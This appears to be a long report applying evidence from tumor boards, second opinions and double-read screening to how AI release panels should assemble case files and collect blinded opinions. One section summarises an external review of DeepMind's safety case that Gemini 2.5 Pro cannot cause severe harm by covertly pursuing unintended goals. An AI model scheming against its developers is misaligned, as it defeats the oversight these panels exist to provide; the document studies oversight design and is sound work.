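Evidence about how panels work is more useful to AI developers than evidence about survival, though it also has limits. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, reviewed 85 studies of how boards are organized and how their members behave, and deliberately excluded survival. They say that researchers still understand too little about how a team's performance affects patient care, largely because studies lack suitable comparison groups. But an observer can see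 that a file was incomplete, a specialist was absent or one person did most of the talking. These faults deprive a panel of information whether it is discussing a tumor or an AI model, and a developer can look for them at the panel's first meeting.

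## Choosing the members and preparing the case file

A British tumor board must have five clinical disciplines present before it starts: surgery, oncology, radiology, pathology and specialist nursing. It also needs a coordinator, who organizes the meeting and records its decisions. Under national guidelines, all five disciplines should contribute to every patient's plan.

### Who attends and who speaks

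In *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*, Soukup, Murtagh and colleagues (2021) filmed breast, colorectal and gynecological boards at three English hospitals and analyzed 24 of the 822 recorded discussions word by word. All five core disciplines spoke in two of the 24 cases (8%), four spoke in nine, three in seven and two in six. The paper's attendance figures show at least one member of each discipline at every meeting. Schweiger and colleagues misread the 8% in their March 2026 review, which states that all core disciplines were present in 8% of cases.

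Even as a measure of participation, 8% may be too low. The researchers excluded cases that came with a specific question for the radiologist, pathologist or oncologist, which is where these specialists would have had the most to say. A radiologist may also stay silent because nobody doubts the scan. Two other percentages in the review also rest on few cases. The 4% figure for inappropriate presentations represents one case in which the team skipped the presentation, and the 8% figure for uncommunicated recommendations represents two cases in which nobody stated the decision aloud.

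Zasada, Harris and colleagues (2023) report better attendance figures in *Investigating the efficiency of lung multi‐disciplinary team meetings*. They observed all eight lung boards in one British region for 12 weeks in 2021, covering 96 meetings and 1,671 discussions. Only 20 meetings (21%) had everyone the national standard requires. Of the other 76, 62 lacked a palliative care specialist. Some gaps were more serious for a board that plans cancer treatment. Five boards each held one to three meetings without a surgeon, six each held two or three without the required oncologist, and one had no pathologist at any of its 12 meetings.

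Attendance lists also don't show who left early. Four teams expected a surgeon to stay for the whole meeting, but the surgeon did so in only two to five of the 12 meetings. Many teams had nobody to replace a member on leave, even when they were otherwise fully staffed.

### Repeat presentations and changed recommendations

When a board lacks a specialist or a test result, it can postpone the case or decide anyway. The lung boards postponed 24% of their discussions. In 14% of all discussions they were waiting for results, and in 7% the patient first had to see a member of the team, for example so that a doctor could judge their fitness for treatment.

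In 37% of the discussions, the patient still had no diagnosis and the same board had already discussed the case. Schweiger and colleagues attribute these repeats to incomplete information, but Zasada and colleagues found several other causes. Some radiologists wanted the meeting to approve each further scan or biopsy. Some doctors had no other chance to talk to a surgeon who worked at a different hospital. Others listed patients out of habit, or because the meeting's records kept patients from getting lost. A fuller file would not have prevented these discussions, but the boards could have avoided many of them by settling routine diagnostic steps in a smaller group.

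If the board decides without the missing information, a doctor may have to change the plan later. Suppose a board recommends surgery on Tuesday, and on Thursday the surgeon learns that the patient has severe heart disease. Canceling the operation may be right, but the radiation oncologist who could have suggested an alternative has no say in what replaces it. Schweiger and colleagues warn that such a decision is no longer multidisciplinary, but they give no figure for how often this happens. In the studies they reviewed, doctors carried out between 64% and 96% of recommendations. The most common reason for not following one, in the most recent studies, was the patient's preference, so the remainder doesn't measure how often doctors acted alone.

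A release panel faces the same risk when it attaches conditions to an approval. If it approves a model on condition that a certain monitor runs, and engineers then find that the monitor doesn't work with the product, one manager may pick a weaker substitute. The panel should say in advance which changes it must review.

### Less surgery for ovarian cancer

Missing input may also change which treatment patients get. *MDT practice determines treatment pathway for patients with advanced ovarian cancer* (Edmondson, 2023) reports on boards at five large British cancer centers over six weeks. Observers attended 870 discussions, 145 of them about advanced ovarian cancer. They rated these with a version of MDT-MODe, a scale that scores the information presented and each discipline's contribution for each case. The scores differed significantly between centers and correlated with the share of patients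 in the surrounding region who had surgery. According to Schweiger and colleagues' summary of the study, surgeons contributed less at centers where high caseloads left little time for each patient, and fewer patients there had operations.

With five centers, there are only five surgery rates to compare, and those rates cover whole regions, not just the 145 patients whose discussions the observers scored. The cause could also run the other way, if centers that favor surgery give their surgeons more time to speak. Baxter (2025) found that differences in their patients do not explain why British centers treat ovarian cancer differently, and suggested that each center's ethos may be responsible. It is also unclear whether patients did worse. The preprint of *MDT practice determines treatment pathway for patients with advanced ovarian cancer* reported no correlation between the scores and overall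 survival, a result that the published abstract omits.

Still, the mechanism is plausible, because people tend to propose the options they know. It would work the same way in a release panel. Without a security engineer who knows how to limit a model's access to other systems, the panel may consider only full release or no release.

### What the files leave out

Zasada and colleagues also recorded what information each lung board had, either on the agenda or from the presentation.

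| Information | Share of discussions, all boards | Lowest and highest board |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for discussion | 97% | 91–99% |
| Scans | 91% | 75–100% |
| Fitness for treatment | 60% | 30–75% |
| Other illnesses | 48% | 28–71% |
| Pathology | 47% | 33–61% |
| Views of patient or family | 12% | 7–21% |
| Psychological and social circumstances | 10% | 5–19% |

Some of these gaps are harmless. About 71% of the patients did not yet have a lung cancer diagnosis, so for many of them no pathology result existed. This doesn't explain why the boards so rarely heard about patients' other illnesses, which a family doctor would usually know about, or about what the patients wanted.

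Results elsewhere are similar for personal information and mixed for other illnesses. *Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care* (Wihl, Rosell and colleagues, 2021) found that Swedish boards heard about other illnesses in about half of cases and about non-medical matters in fewer than 10%. A 2024 study by Gouliaev and colleagues found that Norwegian and Danish lung boards scored well on other illnesses but poorly on social circumstances and the patient's perspective.

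Researchers disagree about how much the personal information matters. A 2016 British study found that boards were more likely to reach a recommendation when they had it, but a 2017 German study by Hahlweg and colleagues found that its absence made no significant difference to the final treatment decision. Neither result shows whether the recommendation suited the patient. Patients' preferences are now the most common reason for departing from recommendations, so boards would probably save work by asking about them first.

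### Whether checklists help

MDT-QuIC is a checklist of the information and steps a board needs for each patient. The main evidence for it is a 2013 study by Lamb and colleagues of discussions about 1,421 patients. Decision-making improved steadily and meetings became shorter. But the boards introduced several measures together, so the study can't show how much the checklist contributed.

A standard referral form may not be enough. Seven of the eight boards in the lung study already had one, but doctors often filled it in badly or didn't send it. One coordinator felt unable to refuse an incomplete referral "because I'm not clinical". A surgeon said that collecting everything for one patient from different computer systems could take up to two hours. Hospitals need to give someone the time to complete the file and the authority to return incomplete referrals. Zasada and colleagues caution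 that returning referrals takes staff time and could harm patients in the short term by delaying their care.

In interviews for *Use of the theoretical domains framework and behaviour change wheel*, participants complained of missing scans, gaps in patients' histories and unprepared presenters at cancer conferences. In response, the designers of a pilot program included regular feedback to the team and a reporting form that prompts the chair to check for the relevant information and state a final decision.

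### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing in AI to an audit of a case file. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

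The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but they found that the case lacked basic information any panel would need.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own threshold, which was a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

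It was also unclear which system the claim covered. "The model" could mean the trained network alone, or the network with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not say whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not say which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose supervision.

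DeepMind expected the case to hold into the "near future" but gave no date or event at which it would expire. The reviewers consider this a fundamental problem because developers are constantly trying to make models more capable, and some improvements that make a product more useful also weaken an argument that the model cannot do something.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. When each of them wrote down what the document's purpose might be, the combined list had 14 entries.

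These gaps affected the conclusions. For example, DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so whether it counts as severe harm depends on a definition that DeepMind should have supplied.

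Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers get the missing items from the developer, along with its hazard analysis and its view of which parts of the argument are weakest. They had to reconstruct some of this material themselves, and they say that with closer contact they could have rejected the file early and asked for what was missing. They also advise reviewers to analyze the risks and look for the weakest parts of the argument before reading the developer's assessment. A developer that has to keep some evidence confidential should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it.

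The review has limits. The team applied the standard for a deployment decision to a document that may have been research. Some of the missing material may exist inside DeepMind. The reviewers also judged the value of their own work, with no second team for comparison. But anyone can check whether a public document defines its key term or gives an expiry date, so those findings don't depend much on the reviewers' judgment.

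In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the broader complaint that safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of release. They argue that aerospace engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. In their view, a file that contains only final test results would omit much of the evidence.

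### Which disciplines to seat

The six-person DeepMind review team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some members had never worked on a safety case. On first reading, the members with more experience in AI, AI evaluation and safety assurance found more of the problems. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result supports choosing panel members for relevant experience over general reputation.

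A release panel could reasonably start with these seats:

- a safety engineer who has worked on safety cases in another industry
- a specialist in AI evaluations, who can judge what the test results support
- a machine learning researcher who did not work on the model
- an expert in each type of harm under review, such as a virologist or a network security specialist
- an engineer who knows the systems in which the model will run
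- someone who speaks for the people who would bear the harm, as nurses often do for patients

The first three match skills on the DeepMind review team. The others follow from the clinical findings about missing options and missing patient views, and nobody has tested them on an AI panel. Developers may also want to add AI reviewers, but selecting them raises separate problems.

The evidence on group size is contradictory. Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *A multicentre cross‐sectional observational study of cancer multidisciplinary teams*, scored all 822 filmed discussions and found that larger groups made better decisions, as measured by a scale that adds up the contributions of different disciplines. Larger groups have more chances to score on such a scale. In another paper on the same discussions, Soukup's team linked larger groups to more negative exchanges as well as more discussion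 of the task, and recommended smaller boards with all core disciplines present. A panel should therefore add a member to cover a missing subject, not just to increase its size.

The list of required roles should also be short. The lung standard names up to ten, and boards failed to meet it at about four meetings in five, mostly because one specialist was missing. If a panel regularly meets without its quorum, members will learn to ignore the rule. It would be safer to decide for each case which roles are essential, name a deputy for each, and postpone the decision if a member and their deputy are both away. The record should also distinguish members who were absent from those who attended but said little. In the pilot *Use of the KT-MCC strategy to improve the quality of decision making*, observers marked an absent specialty as "not applicable" and reserved the lowest score for specialists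 who attended but contributed little.

Rare specialists are easier to recruit when they can attend remotely. In a 2025 study by Salami and colleagues, 91.7% of recommendations from virtual boards were comprehensive, compared with 64.7% of those from boards that met in person. However, in a 2021 survey by Mohamedbhai and colleagues, 69.1% of members said teamwork had declined after their meetings moved online.

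### Members with a stake in the release

The studies of who attends and speaks at tumor boards did not record who stood to gain from a decision. They do show that one specialty can control much of the process. In 15 of the 24 discussions that Soukup and colleagues analyzed in 2021, a surgeon presented the patient and a surgeon made and announced the decision. The equivalent in an AI company would be a product manager who presents a model, joins the debate and then declares the model approved.

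Barrett and colleagues recommend external review partly because developers have "conflicted incentives" and tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. But because they worked at a distance from the developer, they had to work out things that DeepMind's staff could have told them. A panel can get this knowledge and stay independent by treating the developer's team as witnesses. The team writes and presents the case file and answers questions, but it leaves before the panel deliberates and has no vote.

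Members should declare shares in the company, bonuses tied to the launch, earlier work on the model, and contracts they hope to renew. They should also declare any work for a competitor, because a competitor gains from a delay. If a member's conflict is serious, a deputy from the same discipline should take the seat so that the panel keeps the expertise. The people whose product is under review should not choose the members. This rule is hard for an internal panel like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to follow, because the company's leadership appoints its members.

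Outside reviewers can have intellectual stakes too. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the DeepMind review, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, and the review concludes that the method worked well. One of its criticisms is that DeepMind's argument departed from a notation that Bloomfield also helped document. His involvement doesn't make the criticism wrong, but a panel should give it less weight than the missing definition of harm.

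### A one-page checklist for the file

Suppose a developer wants to give 2,000 of its own engineers a new coding model. The checklist below shows what the case file might contain and the finding behind each item.

| Item | Example entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision requested | Internal use by 2,000 engineers for 90 days | Reviewers could not tell what decision DeepMind's case supported |
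| Harm covered | Any incident with over $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, whether from error, misuse or misalignment | DeepMind did not define severe harm |
| System | Model version, tools, memory, guardrails, number of copies | The boundaries of DeepMind's system were unclear |
| Setting | Teams, tasks, code they can change, supervisors | "Internal deployment" could have meant all of Google |
| Development | Training decisions that affect safety | Feakins and colleagues object to relying on tests at release |
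| Tests | Seven of nine finished, two due next week | Lung boards postponed 14% of discussions to wait for results |
| Other known problems | Two unresolved incidents with the previous model | Lung boards heard about other illnesses in 48% of discussions |
| Views of those affected | Comments from customers who rely on the code | Lung boards heard patients' or families' views in 12% of discussions |
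| Remaining doubts | Weakest claim, and why the developer accepts the risk | DeepMind listed objections without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable |
| Withheld evidence | One security report, open to two members | Barrett and colleagues recommend controlled access |
| Expiry | After 90 days, further training or any new tool | DeepMind gave no period of validity |
| Members | Essential seats, deputies, declared interests | Only 21% of lung board meetings had full attendance |

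The coordinator should check the file before sending it to members. They need it before the meeting, which is when the Shanghai board's members eventually got theirs. The panel should fix its list of essential seats only after this check, because completing the file can show that another expert is needed. Suppose the entry under "Setting" reads only "internal use". The coordinator returns the file, and the developer's team replies that 300 of the engineers can change the software that processes customers' payments. The panel now needs an expert in payment security, whom nobody had invited.

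A completed checklist means that the panel can start work, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A team could fill in all twelve rows without making a convincing argument, so members should be free to reject a vague entry or ask for something the list doesn't mention.

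Panels can usually be stricter than hospitals about incomplete files. A cancer patient may get worse while a doctor looks for a missing result, whereas postponing a new coding model mostly means lost time and money for the developer. If waiting would be dangerous, for instance because the new model fixes a security flaw in the old one, the panel could approve a narrower use that the finished tests support and set a date for the remaining tests.

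## Collecting independent opinions before the meeting

Once the coordinator has sent out a complete file, members can form their opinions separately or wait for the meeting and form them together. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from studies of second opinions. Researchers have compared doctors with different training, doctors who knew the earlier conclusion with doctors who didn't, and different ways of combining several opinions into one.

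### The São Paulo spine program

Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein, a private non-profit hospital in São Paulo, gives second opinions to patients whose own surgeon has recommended a spine operation. Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues (2017), in *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, followed 485 patients who came on their insurers' advice in 2011 and 2012. Each patient saw a physiatrist (a doctor who specializes in physical rehabilitation) and an orthopedic surgeon who does not operate on spines. Neither doctor knew the original diagnosis or the proposed operation. They examined the patient separately, then compared their conclusions and tried to agree. If both thought the patient didn't need surgery, the process ended. If they favored surgery or could not agree, they referred the patient to a board of nine senior spine surgeons for a final recommendation.

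The two doctors ruled out surgery for 195 patients and referred 290 to the board, but 60 of those never attended. Of the 425 patients who completed the process, 143 (33.6%) were again advised to have surgery, and only 66 (15.5%) to have the same operation. The hospital recommended treatment without surgery for 235 and found no spinal condition in the other 47.

The second diagnosis matched the original one in 53.0% of the 485 patients. According to the paper's abstract, diagnoses differed in 59.8%, which contradicts the results text and the detailed table. The same percentage of patients were referred to the board, so the abstract's figure is probably a copying error.

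Every patient in these results arrived with a recommendation for surgery. The hospital could confirm the operation, change it or advise against it, but it couldn't add surgery for someone whose doctor had decided against it. The results therefore don't show that two-thirds of the proposed operations were unnecessary. Suppose two doctors assess the same 1,000 people with back pain. Each would operate on 300, but only 150 people are in both groups. If an insurer sends Dr. A's 300 surgical patients to Dr. B, Dr. B will reject half of the operations. If the insurer also sent the other 700 patients, Dr. B would recommend 150 operations that Dr. A had not. The two doctors recommend surgery equally often, but an insurer that sends only surgical patients for review sees only the disagreements that reduce surgery.

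The program's rules pushed the result further in that direction, because the board had to approve any recommendation for surgery but nobody reviewed a decision against it. The 33.6% figure also leaves out the 60 patients who passed the first stage but missed the board. If the board had recommended surgery for them at the same rate as for the patients it saw, the overall share would have been about 37%.

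Lenza and colleagues accept that they cannot know which opinion was correct. Among the patients who chose treatment at the hospital, average pain after a year was 3.1 out of 10 with surgery and 3.4 without it. But the doctors had selected these patients for different treatments, so the comparison may reflect selection bias. Both sets of reviewers also had interests of their own. The first two doctors were salaried employees who might have wanted to prove the service's worth, and the board's surgeons performed the operations on patients who stayed at the hospital.

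The hospital did not record what the physiatrist and the orthopedic surgeon each thought before they talked, so nobody can say how often two blinded reviewers disagreed about the same patient, which is the figure a release panel would most like to know.

The cases that reach a release panel are similarly one-sided. Developers submit models they want to release, so almost any change the panel makes will be a restriction. A panel that restricts half the models it sees may be careful, or it may just have different habits from the developer.

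### Surgery rates and cancer treatment

It is also unclear whether second opinions reduce the number of operations patients eventually have. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* (Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues, 2022) found 12 studies, all observational, and rated 11 as poor quality. Agreement on the need for surgery ranged from 0% to 83%, although the 0% comes from a study in which a board reviewed only 11 patients.

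Two American insurers required patients to see a physiatrist before a spine surgeon. The first used physiatrists in approved spine centers, and operations fell by 29%, from 2.7 to 1.9 per 1,000 members. The second let patients see any physiatrist, and operations rose by about 9% over five years. Its operations had fallen by a similar amount partway through, so some patients may only have postponed surgery. The better training of the first insurer's physiatrists might explain the difference, but so might its program's shorter follow-up.

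A randomized trial in Latin America compared hospitals that required a second opinion before cesarean sections with similar hospitals that did not. According to the review *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, the policy lowered the cesarean rate by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.8), with no significant effect on deaths or intensive care admissions. The effect is small, but this is better evidence than any of the spine studies offer.

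High rates of disagreement are common elsewhere. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) examined a service in which specialists working only from documents did not confirm about two-thirds of first recommendations, mostly for knees, spines, hips and shoulders. However, patients who followed the second opinion were no more satisfied with the result of their treatment than those who did not.

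Cancer studies give a more balanced picture because the patients arrive with many kinds of treatment plan. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) examined 120 second opinions at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Reviewers expected the second opinion to improve the outcome for 42 patients, worsen it for two and make no difference for the other 76. Among the 42, the second opinion removed or reduced surgery in 21 cases and added or extended it in six. Only 13 of the expected improvements came from a changed diagnosis. In the other 29, the specialists accepted the diagnosis and chose a different treatment.

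Doctors from Memorial Sloan Kettering made these judgments about their own hospital's advice, based on expected outcomes, without checking what happened to the patients. The two reviewers for each cancer agreed almost perfectly, but that may be because they shared the hospital's preferences. One of the two worse outcomes came from delay. A patient's tumor bled while the second opinion was in progress, and the patient needed a transfusion.

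The direction of the changes depends partly on whom the patient asks. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 publications and found that second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in up to 69% of cases. In a prostate cancer study in the review, urologists recommended surgery to 71% of patients at the first opinion and 91% at the second, including some with low-risk disease. Unlike the physiatrists in São Paulo, urologists perform surgery themselves.

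Jahanzeb also describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, which indicated that doctors giving second opinions left out minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. An outside AI reviewer who hopes for more work from a developer has a similar reason to keep small doubts private.

### How the first opinion affects the second

Several studies have tested whether knowing a colleague's conclusion makes doctors more likely to agree with it. In *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) surveyed Israeli specialists about cases with no clearly preferable treatment. Their conference abstract, *ARE SECOND-OPINIONS OBJECTIVE?*, gives the sample as 172 orthopedic surgeons and 160 neurologists. According to Weyerstraß and colleagues, the surgeons recommended intervention more often when they knew that the first doctor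 had done so. Other judgments in the survey did not shift. Experienced doctors answered no differently from less experienced ones, so a panel can't assume that its senior members are immune.

Doctors show the same tendency when they look at actual tissue, not only in a written survey, which may not reflect real decisions. HPN's *Potential dangers of first diagnoses* (2022) reports an experiment by Joann Elmore and colleagues in which 149 pathologists interpreted skin biopsies from 90 patients in two phases. Knowing the first diagnosis swayed their second opinions and could make them less accurate.

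The largest study of blinding, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), analyzed mammograms from 1,119,191 women at 43 English breast screening centers. Two readers examined each mammogram, and for about a third of the women the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader found nothing suspicious, the second called the woman back about 2.3% of the time either way.

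These second readers followed a colleague who had flagged a mammogram, but not one who had cleared it. One plausible reason is that readers clear about 95% of mammograms, so the next reader learns very little from a clearance, whereas a flag draws attention to a particular spot. Disagreements go to arbitration for further review, so a false alarm that the second reader copies may never get that review.

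Centers with blinded second readers called back slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96%, against 4.16%), and a slightly larger share of those women had cancer (22.1%, against 20.6%). Overall cancer detection was about the same. Some of this difference must come from the centers themselves, because the first readers at those centers also called back fewer women, and blinding the second reader cannot influence the first. Still, Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in callbacks within six centers that used both methods.

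They also cite a Dutch study in which blinded double reading found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded reading, but led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The Dutch program had no arbitration. Some readers there may also have followed a colleague's clearance, in which case the English pattern isn't universal. Release panels have no data on whether their members tend to follow colleagues' alarms or clearances, so hiding both is safer.

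Blinding also has to be hard to bypass. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves. A shared document has the same weakness if members are only asked not to scroll down to each other's opinions.

### Skin biopsies read by 187 pathologists

Blinding can't give readers knowledge they lack. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) measured how much blinded second opinions improve accuracy. They used 240 biopsies of pigmented skin growths, ranging from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. Each of 187 pathologists read 48 slides alone and assigned each growth to one of five severity classes. Three experienced pathologists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every slide.

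The researchers then calculated what would have happened if these pathologists had given one another second opinions. When two readings of a slide agreed, they took that as the final diagnosis. Otherwise they added a third reading and used the majority diagnosis, or the middle class if all three differed. They worked through every possible combination, about 11.6 million.

| | One reading | Second opinion on every case |
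|---|---|---|
| Too severe (over-diagnosis) | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Too mild (under-diagnosis) | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| All misclassified | 47.9% | 44.8% |

Second opinions halved over-diagnosis but did not change under-diagnosis. The error rates are high partly because the study deliberately used difficult slides, so they don't describe ordinary practice. An "error" here is also only a diagnosis that differs from that of the three reference pathologists, who co-wrote the paper. Growths vary in how abnormal they are, and pathologists have to decide how much abnormality justifies a more serious diagnosis. If the three experts set that threshold lower than most of their colleagues do, some of the under-diagnosis is disagreement about the threshold.

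Training made more difference than the number of readers. The study compared general pathologists with dermatopathologists, who specialize in skin.

| Readers | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| One general pathologist | 52.8% |
| General pathologists for all readings | 50.1% |
| General pathologists, with a dermatopathologist to settle disagreements | 46.0% |
| General pathologist first, then dermatopathologists | 40.7% |
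| One dermatopathologist | 40.5% |
| Dermatopathologists for all readings | 36.7% |

A single specialist did much better than a group of generalists and about as well as a generalist whose work specialists checked. For a release panel with a limited budget, this favors paying for one reader who specializes in biological weapons rather than three AI policy generalists.

The choice of cases for a second opinion also mattered. Getting second opinions only when the first pathologist wanted one reduced misclassification to 45.5%, which was most of the gain from reviewing every case. Getting them only for initial diagnoses of invasive melanoma brought no overall improvement. It reduced over-diagnosis to 3.8% but raised under-diagnosis to 44.7%, because a second reader could overturn a correct melanoma diagnosis but never saw the melanomas that the first reader had missed. A developer would repeat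 this mistake if it sent a model to independent reviewers only after its own staff had found a danger.

Some tests benefit more from second opinions. A commentary by Cutler and Kolter reports that second opinions on breast biopsies cut misclassification from 24.7% to 18%. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, a Chinese study of laboratory markers in breast cancer, agreement with the reference scores rose from 80.9% to 90.9%. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports that second opinions at a specialist melanoma unit differed from the first diagnosis in 56% of 121 cases. Where the diagnosis changed radically, the original had been too severe about as often as too mild.

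### Independent and shared errors

Second opinions can halve one kind of error and leave another unchanged. Suppose three readers each get 20% of cases wrong, their errors are independent, and the panel follows the majority. The panel is wrong when exactly two readers err (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%) or when all three do (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). Its total error rate is 10.4%, about half that of a single reader.

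Now suppose that every reader gets the same 15% of cases wrong, perhaps because the evidence is missing from the file. Each reader still gets 20% of all cases wrong, so each must err on about 5.9% of the remaining 85%. A majority errs on about 1% of those remaining cases. The panel's total error rate is therefore 15% plus 0.85 × 1%, or about 15.8%, and adding more readers barely lowers it.

| Number of readers | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if 15% of cases fool everyone |
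|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 15.0% |

Shared error also makes agreement less reassuring. If the question is yes or no and the three readers err independently, a unanimous answer is wrong only 1.5% of the time. If 15% of cases mislead all three readers, a unanimous answer is wrong about 17% of the time, which is hardly better than asking one person. A panel can't tell from the votes alone whether its members' errors are independent or shared.

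The same formula helps explain the skin results. If each reader makes a given error with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least two of three make it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If every slide had been equally difficult and every error independent, second opinions would have cut under-diagnosis from 41.6% to 37.5% and over-diagnosis from 6.3% to 1.1%. Both actual rates were higher than that, so the pathologists must have tended to make the same errors on the same slides.

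Pooling opinions moves the diagnosis of each slide toward the one most pathologists would give. If 20% of pathologists would under-diagnose a slide, a majority of three does so about 10% of the time, but if 80% would, the majority does so about 90% of the time, because the few who are right are usually outvoted. Across the whole set of slides, these gains and losses canceled out. Single readings rated moderately abnormal moles too mild 62.8% of the time, and second opinions raised that to 65.8%. Over-diagnosis was rarer and more scattered, so a second pathologist usually didn't repeat it.

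For a release panel, the most likely source of shared error is the file its members read. Blinding can't correct test results that understate what a model can do. The remedy is to give some readers raw logs or time to run their own tests, so that the panel doesn't rely on the same evidence throughout. AI reviewers can share errors too, especially when they come from the same developer.

### Rare faults and lone alarms

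Majority rule has another drawback when a fault is hard to see. Suppose each of three independent readers has a 30% chance of spotting a serious fault and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound model.

| | One reader | Majority of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots a real fault | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Raises a false alarm | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Majority rule catches fewer faults than a single reader would, because a reader who spots a fault will usually be the only one who does. Acting on any reader's alarm is three times as likely to catch the fault as majority rule, but it also produces nine or ten times as many false alarms. If ten models out of 200 have the fault, majority rule catches about two of them and produces five false alarms, while acting on any alarm catches six or seven and produces about 51.

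Breast screening programs have faced this choice on a large scale. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms read under a rule that either reader could call a woman back. The first readers called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 (21%) had cancer. The second readers called back another 612, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer and 530 did not. A strict majority rule would have missed those 82 cancers, although some were small and slow-growing and might never have harmed the patient.

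Norway uses a compromise in which the two readers discuss any mammogram that either finds suspicious and decide whether to call the woman back, with a third reader if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women screened under this system. Of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, 697 (23%) had been flagged by only one reader. In their discussions, the readers also dismissed about three-quarters of the mammograms that only one of them had flagged, which spared some 27,000 women further tests.

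Some of the dismissals were wrong. Another 911 women learned that they had cancer within two years of a screening that had not found it. Readers had discussed and dismissed 117 of these cases, and both readers had originally cleared 735. Not all of the 735 were shared errors, because a tumor may be invisible at screening and grow afterwards. Earlier research suggests that readers who know where to look can see 20–25% of such cancers on the previous mammogram. No rule for handling alarms could have helped the 735 women, because neither reader had raised an alarm.

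Women whose alarms the readers dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer between screenings as women whom both readers had cleared. Their risk was only about 4 in 1,000, so most dismissals were correct. But dismissed alarms still helped identify women at higher risk, and Martiniussen and colleagues see a case for following these women more closely.

A release panel can investigate lone alarms more easily than a screening program can. With ten major releases a year and the error rates above, acting on any alarm would lead to two or three unnecessary investigations a year. That number would grow quickly if readers looked separately for many kinds of fault. With eight kinds, each with a separate 27% chance of a false alarm, about 92% of sound models would trigger at least one. The panel therefore needs a minimum standard for what counts as an alarm, and it should check each alarm before refusing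 a release because of it.

### A blind reading procedure for a release panel

Every member who will take part in the decision should read the file alone before the meeting. At least two members with real expertise in the area should examine each type of severe harm. If the panel has only one suitable expert, the coordinator should find a second from outside, because a generalist would probably add little. For each of these harms, one reader should work from raw logs or run new tests, and the other can start from the developer's results.

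Readers have to know what the developer is asking for, just as the doctors in São Paulo could infer that somebody had recommended surgery. The coordinator can still withhold the developer's risk rating, the opinions of earlier reviewers and the other members' answers. Each reader then submits a short form that nobody can edit afterwards. It should contain:

- a recommendation to release the model, release it with conditions or hold it back
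- an estimate of the probability of severe harm during the period of approval
- the most serious fault the reader found, and the test or log that shows it
- anything the reader did not check or isn't qualified to judge
- the result that would change the reader's mind

The coordinator waits until then to release the developer's own risk assessment and the other members' forms. Readers now have the context that blinding withheld, and they may revise their opinions in a separate entry that gives a reason. The separate entry preserves their original answers, the kind of record the São Paulo hospital failed to keep. If members always agree on their forms, the coordinator should check whether they all relied on the same test.

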